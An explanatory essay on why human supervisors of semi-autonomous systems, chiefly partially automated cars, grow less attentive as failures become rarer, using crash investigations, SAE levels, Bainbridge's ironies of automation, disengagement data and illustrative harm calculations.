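# Human attention and oversight of semi-autonomous systems: why lower intervention rates can raise harm per accident

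## Supervised automation and the ways its harm is counted

In supervised automation, a machine performs a task while a person watches it and corrects its failures. Pilots supervise autopilots, plant operators supervise control systems, and many motorists supervise cars that can steer themselves. Researchers have worried about this arrangement for more than forty years. When a machine seldom fails, its supervisor has little reason to keep watching, and a failure that nobody is watching for may do more damage than one that somebody catches partway through.

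A car has steered itself along a motorway for an hour, keeping its lane and its distance from the car ahead, while the driver has watched the road without intervening. The car ahead then swerves into the next lane, revealing a stationary vehicle. The sensors do not register it as an obstacle, and the dashboard shows no warning. Braking now depends on whether the driver is still watching the road.

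Something similar happened in San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February 2024. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the crash. A Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving hands-free at 74.7 mph when the car ahead changed lanes to avoid a stationary Honda. The Ford hit the Honda, and according to the Ford's data, neither its driver nor the system braked or steered beforehand. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. Investigators judged that the Ford's driver had been distracted, probably by the navigation screen.

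### Where a person still has to watch

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by how they divide driving between the system and the person. At Level 0, the person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must still watch for hazards and respond to them. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person may look away but must take over when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 4 system also drives within set conditions, but it doesn't need a person to take over because it can bring the car to a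 safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can drive without those limits. In PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page handout for the public, the Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise", while the Level 3 instruction is "When the feature requests, you must drive".

The attention problem is plainest at Level 2. SAE International acknowledges in its definition that Level 2 features cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the driver has to cover those events without knowing when they will come. Above 65 mph, for example, the Ford's cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even if the sensors detect it, unless they have previously detected it moving. Ford chose this because sensors at long range can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for nothing is also dangerous. But according to the NTSB, the owner's manual does not specifically mention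 the limit, so a driver could have read all of it and still expected the car to brake.

The difficulty at Level 3 is resuming driving at short notice, because the person is allowed to read or answer messages instead of watching the road. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks the person to take over. Experiments can test whether that is enough time.

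A company developing a Level 4 car often puts a safety driver in the test vehicle. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* describes a safety driver as someone who normally sits in a driving position and can take over. SAE International assigns levels by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so the prototype counts as Level 4 even during testing. But the safety driver's job is much like a Level 2 driver's, which is to watch constantly and step in without being asked. There is hardly any guidance for doing this job remotely. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* excludes remote fallback test driving on the grounds that too little is known about it.

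The levels also describe people's roles, not their behaviour, so a car's level shows who should be watching but not whether anyone is. A driver who has stopped monitoring the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the person the design relies on.

Level 2 is more than a brief stage on the way to something better. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Mercedes-Benz won US approval for a Level 3 system in 2023, but it worked only up to about 40 mph and the company is now backing away from it. Its replacement is a more capable Level 2 system that follows a route from one address to another, with hands-free motorway driving at up to 85 mph. Bierenkoven, who tried it in San Francisco in November 2026, notes in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that the driver must still keep watch.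 General Motors plans to sell a system that lets drivers look away on the motorway in 2028, according to Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026), and other manufacturers are aiming for similar dates. Until then, cars will do more of each trip, but drivers will still have to watch the road.

### Requested and unprompted interventions

An intervention is any takeover or correction by the supervisor. Some interventions begin with a takeover request, which is an alert the system sounds when it detects that it is near its limits. Others are unprompted, and the supervisor has to notice the problem without help.

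SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between being receptive and monitoring. A person can hear the alarm without monitoring it, as long as they are awake and within earshot. Level 3 requires only this receptivity. Receptivity is also enough for some breakdowns that trigger no request to take over, such as a burst tyre, because the person feels the car pull to one side. Level 2 requires monitoring, which means watching the road and how the car responds to it.

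Unprompted interventions depend far more on attention than prompted ones. A takeover request alerts the supervisor to a problem and usually leaves some time to deal with it. Without one, the supervisor must already be looking in the right direction, recognise the hazard, and work out that the machine is not going to act. The last step is difficult because a car closing on a stopped vehicle looks the same for a second or two whether or not it is about to brake, and a driver who has seen it brake correctly hundreds of times will be inclined to wait.

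An automation failure is any situation that the system handles wrongly or cannot handle, so that harm follows unless someone acts. Many of these situations are not malfunctions. SAE International's narrower term, "system failure", covers only faults that stop a system working as designed, and excludes lapses that come from the inherent limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 design. The wider term is more useful for questions of harm because it includes cases like Ford's cruise control, which was working as designed when it did not respond to stationary cars at 70 mph.

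All this makes the intervention rate, the number of interventions per mile or per hour, ambiguous. Suppose a system fails 100 times over some distance and its supervisor notices 95 of the failures. If the system fails 100 times again over the same distance and a bored supervisor notices only 60, the intervention rate falls by more than a third even though the system hasn't improved.

### Complacency and the conditions close to it

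Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for, and detecting its failures less well as a result. Calling someone complacent therefore requires a judgment about how much monitoring was appropriate. Someone who looks away from a machine that needs only an occasional glance is not complacent.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental studies, finds that complacency arises when other work competes for the supervisor's attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

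Vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch. It doesn't depend on automation or trust, so a guard watching a quiet security monitor will suffer from it even with no other task. Complacency can set in during the second minute of a journey if the driver already thinks the car can manage and picks up a phone.

Automation bias affects how people use a machine's advice. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic program makes an error of commission, and one who misses a tumour because the program did not flag it makes an error of omission. Omission errors look much like complacency, and the 2010 review treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. Where a distinction is useful, a complacent supervisor is roughly one who does not look, while a biased one may see evidence against the machine and still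 follow the machine.

People supervising automation can also lose situation awareness, which means they don't know what is going on at the moment. A driver may grab the wheel within a second of a takeover request without knowing whether the next lane is free. Skill fades more slowly, over months or years without practice, and a person whose skill has faded may handle an emergency badly even when fully alert and informed.

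### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why these problems tend to occur together. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can specify. They leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate, including the abnormal cases. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to human factors engineering as a whole, which tends to treat human variability as a liability although its own remedies depend on that variability.

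Operators take over when something is wrong, which requires more manual skill than usual. But that skill fades with disuse, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. After years of monitoring, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Such an operator overcorrects, makes the process swing around its target, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the correction.

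Taking over also requires knowledge. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Operators also need time to learn the plant's present state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must act at once has only minimal information.

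Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control.

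Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Operators who handle frequent alarms get their practice during normal work.

This argument is mostly reasoning from a handful of studies, and the experimental proof of complacency came later. It also fits cars imperfectly. Most motorists still drive by hand for part of nearly every trip, so their skills should fade more slowly than a plant operator's. But a plant operator may have several minutes to respond, while a car at 75 mph covers more than 30 metres every second. Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Level 2 driving relies on a person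 to handle such failures.

### Four measures of harm

Bainbridge's argument concerns whether people handle failures well, but not how bad the resulting accidents are or how much harm there is overall. Writers can easily confuse these three questions, and four measures help to keep them apart. Accidents per mile is the number of crashes divided by distance. Harm per failure is the total damage divided by the number of automation failures, including those that the supervisor corrected in time. Harm per accident is the average damage in an accident. Harm per mile is the total damage divided by distance, which equals accidents per mile multiplied by harm per accident.

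Suppose an older system fails 1,000 times in a million miles and its supervisors miss 1% of the failures. Each miss leads to an accident that costs $20,000. A newer system fails only 100 times over the same distance, but its supervisors watch less and miss a larger share of the failures. When they miss one, they also brake later or not at all, so each accident costs $36,000. The figures are invented, and the last two columns differ only in how much attention has declined.

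| Per million miles | Older system | Newer system, 5% missed | Newer system, 8% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failures | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Successful interventions | 990 | 95 | 92 |
| Accidents | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Harm per failure | $200 | $1,800 | $2,880 |
| Harm per accident | $20,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Total harm | $200,000 | $180,000 | $288,000 |

With 5% missed, each accident is much worse, but total harm falls slightly. With 8% missed, there are still fewer accidents than before, but total harm rises by 44%. The intervention rate drops by about nine-tenths in both cases, so a company that tracked only interventions would see nearly the same improvement in each. Harm per failure is also a poor guide to safety when used alone, because it rises ninefold even when total harm falls.

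Harm per accident can also mislead because it rises when automation prevents mainly minor accidents. Suppose the older system's ten accidents were eight bumps at $10,000 each and two serious crashes at $60,000 each. If better automation prevents six of the bumps and changes nothing else, the average rises from $20,000 to $35,000, although no accident has become worse. This case-mix effect would appear even if every supervisor paid perfect attention.

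Measured harm also depends on whose injuries are counted. In the San Antonio crash, the person using the automation had minor injuries and a person in another car died. If only the occupants of automated cars were counted, that crash would be classed as mild.

The worry about supervised automation therefore contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that attention falls as failures become rarer, which researchers can test by tracking where people look and what they miss. The second is that this loss of attention raises harm per accident. Testing it requires comparing accidents of a similar kind, because a change in the mix of accidents could also raise the average. Attention could fall without harm per accident rising, for instance if emergency braking took most of the speed out of the collisions that drivers missed. The third and strongest claim is that harm per mile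 rises, so that the more reliable system leaves people worse off. To establish this, researchers need the distance driven as well as the accidents, and a fair comparison with the same drivers on the same roads using the older system or no automation.

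## How expected damage depends on failure rate, attention and impact speed

Harm per mile is the product of three quantities. Let f be the number of automation failures over a given distance, and let m be the miss probability, which is the chance that the supervisor doesn't correct a failure in time to prevent an accident. Let s be the average harm per accident. The total harm H over that distance is then

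H = f × m × s

As long as each missed failure causes one accident, this follows from arithmetic and holds for any system and any supervisor. A driver who brakes too late to avoid a collision counts as having missed the failure, but the late braking still lowers s.

The three quantities don't move separately. Both m and s depend on how closely the supervisor watches, and that depends partly on f, if only because a sensible person may not want to put effort into watching for something that rarely happens. An engineer who cuts f by 90% may therefore also change m and s by unknown amounts.

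### When improvement backfires

Suppose an update takes the three quantities from f₁, m₁ and s₁ to f₂, m₂ and s₂. Total harm rises if f₂ × m₂ × s₂ is larger than f₁ × m₁ × s₁, which is the same as

(m₂ × s₂) / (m₁ × s₁) > f₁ / f₂

Harm per failure is m × s. Making failures rarer raises total harm only if harm per failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If failures become ten times rarer, harm per failure has to grow more than tenfold for total harm to rise.

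The figures below are invented. They cover 10,000 miles of driving, and one unit of harm is the average harm of an accident with the oldest system.

| System and supervisor | Failures (f) | Miss probability (m) | Harm per accident (s) | Accidents (f × m) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails often, closely watched | 10 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fails seldom, poorly watched | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
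| Fails seldom, fairly well watched | 1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Almost never fails, barely watched | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

When failures become ten times rarer and the supervisor watches poorly, harm per failure rises from 0.01 to 0.4, a factor of 40, so total harm quadruples. If the supervisor watches fairly well instead, harm per failure rises by a factor of only 7.5. Total harm then falls by a quarter, even though each accident does 50% more harm than before.

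The break-even point lies between these two cases. If each accident does twice as much harm as before, total harm stays the same when the supervisor misses 5% of failures.

There is also a limit to how much inattention can undo an improvement, because m cannot exceed 1 and a collision cannot be worse than one with no braking. If unbraked collisions average 3 units of harm, total harm can't exceed 3f, even if the supervisor is asleep. Once the system fails less than once in 300,000 miles, total harm has to be lower than with the oldest system. This is no longer guaranteed if people use the better system at higher speeds, because unbraked collisions then do more harm.

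The miss probability can also rise when the supervisor is as attentive as before. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a supervisor's chance of success depends on the mix of failures, which changes as the system develops. Suppose nine of the ten failures in the first row of the table are obvious, such as drifting towards the verge, and the driver misses 0.1% of failures like these. The tenth is subtle, and the driver misses 9.1% of failures like it, so the average miss probability is 1%. If engineers fix the nine obvious failures, the average rises to 9.1% with no change in attention, and accidents fall by 9%. To show that attention has slipped, researchers have to compare how people handle the same kind of failure.

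### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this reasoning to safety drivers in prototype cars. They treat the car and its supervisor as a single system, whose failure rate includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the fraction of those failures the supervisor doesn't handle. They argue that a company testing on public roads should show that its safety drivers are alert and can handle failures. It should also show that the car fails in a pattern people can supervise, which a low failure rate does not guarantee.

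They describe five regions that a car may pass through as it improves:

1. **Frequent dangerous failures.** The car tries to leave the road every few seconds. Nobody should be testing it in public.
2. **Moderately frequent failures.** The driver expects trouble within seconds or minutes and so tends to stay alert. The main risks are a poor response and, eventually, fatigue.
3. **Infrequent failures.** The driver may lose focus, but the car still fails often enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision".
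4. **Very infrequent failures, most of which the car detects.** The car warns the driver early enough that even a fairly disengaged person can take over. Level 3 cars are meant to work this way.
5. **Essentially no failures.** The driver is there in case this belief turns out to be wrong.

The supervisor becomes less reliable at each step down this list, but total risk peaks in the valley. Beyond it, failures become rarer faster than supervision gets worse. The invented figures above follow the same pattern: harm per failure grows 40-fold as failures drop from ten to one under poor supervision, but only another 4.5-fold as they drop by a further factor of 100.

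Koopman and Osyk's two curves are also hypothetical. One is for a supervisor who copes relatively well, and the other is for a supervisor who copes less well. The second curve includes a stretch where the test car is more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver. Because neither curve is based on measurements, a company cannot use them to work out whether its fleet is in the valley, or whether the valley exists for its cars.

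The backfire condition compares a system with its own earlier version, not with an ordinary car, so a car could become more dangerous than it was last year and still be safer than a human driver.

Koopman and Osyk's practical advice is better supported than the curves. They argue that supervision should become stricter as failures go from moderately frequent to infrequent, even though a company might relax it because the improving car seems to need less. In their view, the need for stricter supervision fades only when the car by itself approaches the safety of a human driver. Their advice follows as long as supervisors do become less reliable as failures become rarer, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

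### Treating human and machine errors as independent

A simpler calculation, which assumes that drivers' miss rate and the harm per accident stay the same as failures become rarer, predicts much less harm. Suppose tests show that drivers miss 1% of failures when a system fails ten times per 10,000 miles, and the system then improves to one failure over the same distance. If drivers still missed 1% of failures and harm per accident stayed at 1, total harm would be 0.01 per 10,000 miles. The poorly watched system in the table does 40 times that much harm, and the fairly well watched one does 7.5 times as much.

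Multiplying f by m is correct, but using a value of m measured under different conditions is a mistake, because the supervisor's lapses depend partly on how reliable the machine is.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, does a calculation of this kind for AI models that help scientists spot laboratory hazards. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%, the chance that both miss the same hazard is 20% × 30%, or 6%. An AI too inaccurate to work alone would thus cut missed hazards by 70%. Radpour recognises that errors are most dangerous when they are correlated, for instance because people defer to a wrong answer, but argues that they stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits. The 6% figure depends on that being true.

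One reason to doubt it is that some cases are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. Even if the reader and the software examine the X-rays separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(human misses) + covariance

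The covariance is positive if the researcher and the AI tend to miss the same hazards, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Suppose half of the laboratory hazards are easy to spot and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 10% and 50%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 30%, which multiply to 6%. But both miss 0.5% of the easy hazards and 17.5% of the hard ones, an average of 9%.

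For a car, the hard hazard might be fog or an oddly shaped load on the road, since either can defeat both the sensors and the driver's eyes.

Strigini and colleagues were also unsure that a reader behaves the same way with the software as without it. They therefore proposed a more general formula:

P(human fails) = P(human fails, given that the machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails, given that the machine fails) × P(machine fails)

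Here the human makes the final decision, so when the human fails, the whole system fails. In the laboratory example, suppose the researcher acts on every hazard the AI flags but, through reliance on it, misses two-thirds of the 30% it does not flag. Together they miss 20% of all hazards, the same share the researcher would have missed alone. If the researcher relies on the AI any more heavily, it makes the laboratory less safe. In supervised driving, the chance that the human fails given that the machine fails is m, which researchers can measure only while people are using the machine.

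Some evidence from medicine supports this dependence. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) treat independence as an idealised baseline that may not hold in practice. Across seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which the AI's much higher accuracy makes people less likely to correct its errors. They also found that a person and an AI can together be more accurate than either alone, despite automation bias, if the two tend to make different errors. Accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, so the study is relevant to m but provides little information about s.

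### How delay raises impact speed

Inattention can raise s because a late reaction uses up the distance in which a car could have slowed down. Take a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) with a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead. When the driver brakes, the car loses 7 m/s of speed every second, which is hard braking. Until then it covers 30 metres per second. If the driver brakes after t seconds, the impact speed v is given by

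v² = 30² − 2 × 7 × (100 − 30t)

The car stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or less.

A driver who brakes after one second has 70 metres left and needs 64 to stop, so the car stops about 6 metres short of the obstacle. The longest safe delay is about 1.2 seconds. After two seconds the car hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s, and after three seconds at about 28 m/s, close to the 30 m/s of a car that never brakes. Impact speed rises most steeply just past the longest safe delay. A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds is 0.3 seconds too late and hits the obstacle at 11 m/s (25 mph).

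To estimate the risk of death at these speeds, researchers fit curves to records of real crashes. For people inside a car, they commonly use delta V, the change in the car's speed during the collision. A car that hits a rigid wall loses all its speed, so its delta V is roughly its impact speed. A car that hits a stationary car of the same weight has a delta V of about half its impact speed, because the two cars move off together.

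Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted such curves for the US road safety regulator, using crashes from 2010 to 2015. For frontal crashes, the probability that an occupant dies is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(9.0422 − 0.1571D))

where D is delta V in miles per hour. For people on foot, Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 crashes involving people aged 16 or over. They estimated the risk of death at 10% for an impact at 50 km/h, 50% at 68 km/h and 90% at 86 km/h.

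The table applies both curves to the car in the example. The last column covers the case where the obstacle is a person, such as someone who has got out of a broken-down car.

| Delay before braking | Impact speed | Occupant's risk of death, hitting a similar stationary car | Occupant's risk of death, hitting a rigid obstacle | Pedestrian's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | No impact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
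| 1.5 seconds | 11 m/s (41 km/h) | 0.09% | 0.6% | Under 10% |
| 2 seconds | 18 m/s (66 km/h) | 0.3% | 7% | Just under 50% |
| 3 seconds | 28 m/s (99 km/h) | 1.5% | 66% | Over 90% |
| No braking | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.3% | 82% | Over 90% |

The risk to the pedestrian is far higher when braking is delayed by 2 seconds than by 1.5 seconds. For occupants of a car that hits a similar car, the risk is low in every case, but it is about 25 times higher with no braking than with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

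These percentages are rough. Wang's data covers only crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing, leaves out occupants of cars more than ten years old, and lacks delta V for many cases. The curve is also less reliable at very high delta V, as in the rigid-obstacle column. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) includes Joksch's rule that the chance of a death in a two-vehicle collision is (delta V / 31.74 m/s)⁴. That gives 5% for the unbraked crash into a similar car, about twice Wang's figure, though Joksch's rule covers any death in the collision and Wang's curve covers a single occupant.

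The two sources agree more closely on how fast the risk grows. In both, the risk is about five times higher after a three-second delay than after a two-second one. In Wang's separate curve for rear-end crashes, which is based mostly on mild collisions, it is ten times higher.

Harm also depends on the mass and shape of the vehicles. If a 2,200 kg car hits a stationary 1,400 kg car at 30 m/s, the heavier car's speed changes by about 12 m/s and the lighter car's by about 18 m/s. The people in the lighter car are therefore hit harder, although they had no part in supervising the system. For pedestrians, bonnet height matters a lot. Monfort and Mueller estimated that an impact at 56 km/h carries a 52% risk of serious or fatal injury from a vehicle as tall as the median car in their sample, and about 90% from one as tall as the median pickup.

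The delay determines both whether a crash happens and how bad it is, but m and s need not rise together. For example, in 1,000 failures like the one above, each with a similar stationary car as the obstacle, an attentive driver might brake within a second in 990 cases and never brake in the other ten. Those ten crashes carry an average risk of death of 2.3%. A less attentive driver might brake within a second in 900 cases, after 1.5 seconds in 90 and never in ten. This driver has 100 crashes, with an average risk of death of 0.3%. The total risk of death is about a third higher than for the attentive driver, but harm per accident is more than four-fifths lower.

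So inattention raises harm per accident only if it adds mostly long delays. A driver who reads a message without looking up fits that description better than one who glances away and looks back. Automatic emergency braking counters the effect by limiting the longest delays. If it always braked hard 40 metres from the obstacle, no car in the example would hit at more than about 18 m/s, however inattentive its driver.

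### Averages that rise because minor accidents disappear

The case-mix effect can be far larger than any real change in how bad accidents are. Suppose a fleet has 90 minor accidents that each cause 1 unit of harm and 10 severe ones that each cause 50, so the average harm per accident is 5.9. If a better system prevents 80 of the minor accidents and none of the severe ones, the average rises to 25.5, even though total harm falls by 14%, from 590 to 510.

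An analyst can remove the effect by holding the mix of accidents constant. Suppose the severe accidents also become worse, causing a harm of 60 each instead of 50. The plain average is now 30.5, about five times the original. Weighting the new figures by the old mix of 90% minor and 10% severe gives 6.9, which is 17% above the original 5.9. Inattention could explain at most that 17%. Total harm is now 610, slightly more than at the start, so even a modest real increase in severity can cancel the benefit of the better system.

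This correction works only if the analyst sorts accidents by something other than severity, such as the type of road or the direction of impact. Suppose drivers start braking later and some minor rear-end collisions become severe. If the categories are "minor" and "severe", these collisions move from one to the other, and the correction removes the effect the analyst was looking for. Counting severe accidents per mile avoids the problem, because that rate doesn't depend on the number of minor accidents.

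### Why fewer interventions may not mean a safer system

Severe accidents are rare, so people who want quick evidence of progress often count interventions instead. Developers testing self-driving cars in California report their disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves automated mode and a person takes control. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats these reports as one of the most reliable public sources on how dependable the cars are. According to the paper, the robotaxi company Waymo went from about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 to about 60,000 in 2023. The paper equates one disengagement per 60,000 miles with one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which implies that between one in 12 and one in 50 disengagements would otherwise have been an accident.

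Waymo's cars may well have improved, but the count alone can't show it. The number of interventions I is

I = f × (1 − m) + u

where f × (1 − m) is the number of failures that the supervisor catches and u is the number of unnecessary takeovers. All three quantities on the right can change, and two of them depend on the person.

Suppose a car fails ten times per 10,000 miles. Over that distance, a nervous new safety driver misses 1% of the failures and makes 20 unnecessary takeovers, for a total of about 30 interventions. Some months later, the same driver trusts the car, misses 20% of the failures and makes only five unnecessary takeovers. Interventions have dropped to 13, so the company's figures look more than twice as good, but the software is identical and the accident rate is 20 times higher.

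The example is invented, but the problem is well known to people who assess these cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that disengagements may become rarer as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system has not changed. It adds that the California reports don't record road type, although driving mainly on motorways is likely to produce fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets.

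Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, partly because this gives companies an incentive to improve the rate without making the car safer. They also expect drivers to become worse at stepping in as the software improves, because drivers will be less aware of the situation and slower to believe that help is needed. They argue that a long downward trend doesn't remove the problem, since a single update can make a car worse and a forecast based on the trend won't reflect the change until failures occur.

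Unnecessary takeovers can make up most of the count. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution because they did not trust the car enough. Some of those precautions may have been wise, so the 80% is not an estimate of u.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a better way to separate the two, in which Waymo simulates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the disengagement and let it drive on in simulation for a few seconds. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, they also simulate how that person would probably have reacted, since a driver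 behind a slowing car would normally slow down too.

In 6.1 million miles of driving with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact, according to simulations. Schwall and colleagues count every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, so many of these were presumably routine. The simulations showed contact in 29 cases, which implies a total of more than 29,000 disengagements. A change in how readily drivers took over for ordinary reasons would therefore have affected the disengagement count far more than any change in the number of dangerous failures.

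There were also 18 actual contacts, one of them in a car with nobody behind the wheel. In 14 of the 18, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a safety driver could do little to prevent, so 18 contacts out of a total of 47 does not mean that the supervisors missed 38% of the dangerous situations. The data is also old. Waymo has since driven millions of miles with passengers and no safety driver, and those trips have no safety-driver takeovers to count.

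This kind of simulation can identify unnecessary takeovers, but it starts from disengagements, so it can't find failures that nobody noticed. Zhao and colleagues point out that sometimes neither the car nor the driver notices a dangerous situation, and it ends harmlessly by luck. Any estimate of m should include these cases, although they produce no disengagement or accident. In an experiment, researchers can create the failures themselves, so they know how many occurred.

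## Why a supervisor may choose to pay less attention as automation improves

The miss probability depends partly on how hard the supervisor tries to stay attentive. Watching a road that needs no action is dull and tiring, and it leaves less room for talking, reading or thinking about something else. Economists treat attention like other kinds of effort and assume people put in more when the benefit is greater. On this view, a supervisor who relaxes as a system improves may be choosing sensibly, although psychologists disagree about when low monitoring counts as an error.

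### When more attention is worth its cost

Let a be the amount of attention, C(a) its cost to the supervisor, and m(a) the chance of missing a failure, which falls as attention rises. Let f be the chance of a failure in an hour, and L the loss that the supervisor bears in an accident. An hour of supervision then has an expected cost of

C(a) + f × m(a) × L

To keep this as low as possible, the supervisor adds attention until the last bit costs as much as it saves:

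marginal cost of attention = f × extra chance of catching a failure × L

If failures become ten times rarer, the expected benefit of a little more attention falls tenfold, however closely the supervisor is already watching. The last bit of attention is then no longer worth the effort, so the supervisor watches less closely.

Suppose close watching costs a driver $3 an hour in effort and misses 1% of failures. Casual watching costs $1 and misses 10%, and hardly watching costs nothing and misses 60%. An accident costs the driver $10,000. With these invented figures, the driver's cheapest choice changes as the system improves.

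| Failure rate | Driver's cheapest choice | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Driver's expected cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | Close watching | 10 | $4.00 |
| 1 in 500 hours | Casual watching | 20 | $3.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | Casual watching | 10 | $2.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | Hardly watching | 6 | $0.60 |

When failures become five times rarer, accidents double. The driver is still better off, because casual watching saves $2 an hour in effort and adds only $1 in expected accident costs. More generally, a better system cannot leave supervisors worse off if they know the failure rate and bear the whole loss, because they could watch as closely as before and have lower expected accident costs.

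A smoother version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each unit of attention costs c, and the miss probability is m = e^(−ka), so that every extra unit removes the same fraction of the remaining misses. The supervisor's best choice then gives

f × m = c / (k × L)

The failure rate no longer appears on the right-hand side. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, the supervisor becomes ten times more likely to miss a failure, so accidents are just as frequent as before. Once the supervisor has stopped watching altogether, accidents fall in proportion to failures. If misses instead become harder to remove as the supervisor watches more closely, accidents fall as the system improves, but by less than failures do. If misses become easier to remove, accidents rise. Total harm changes in the same way if harm per accident stays constant.

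However, few supervisors know f. The owner of a car that fails once in 10,000 hours may never see it fail, and may come to act as if it never will. A supervisor who underestimates f can end up worse off when the system improves.

A long run without errors is some evidence that fewer will follow, so it can be reasonable for a supervisor to relax. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed two archives of work by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Models that took account of recent errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis is exploratory, and the error labels in one archive are provisional. The paper's advice on when to take back control also assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, but someone who has stopped checking may not notice the first one.

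### When other people bear part of the loss

Suppose each accident in the example also costs other people $30,000. The driver makes the same choices, because the driver counts only their own $10,000. When failures go from one in 100 hours to one in 500, the driver's cost still falls from $4 to $3 an hour. But the total cost, including the driver's effort, rises from $7 to $9 an hour. Close watching would reduce the total to $3.80 and cost the driver only 20 cents an hour more than casual watching.

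In the San Antonio crash, the person who died was in the other car, so the driver did not bear the whole loss. Most drivers care whether they kill someone, and they may fear prosecution, so L includes more than the harm from their own injuries. But it can still be much less than the whole loss.

Liability law can close some of the gap by making careless people pay. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models this as a game. Each road user chooses a level of care, and more care by either party makes a crash less likely and less severe. The manufacturer sets the automated vehicles' level of care by deciding how good their sensors will be. A lawmaker chooses a rule that divides the loss between the parties according to how far each fell short of a required standard.

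In simulations by Di and colleagues, human drivers took less care when they believed the roads had become safer, and the choice of liability rule greatly affected total costs. But these drivers shared the road with automated vehicles rather than supervising them. The automated vehicles were Level 5, and Di and colleagues explicitly leave out Levels 2 and 3 because modelling them would require a deeper understanding of how people interact with the machine.

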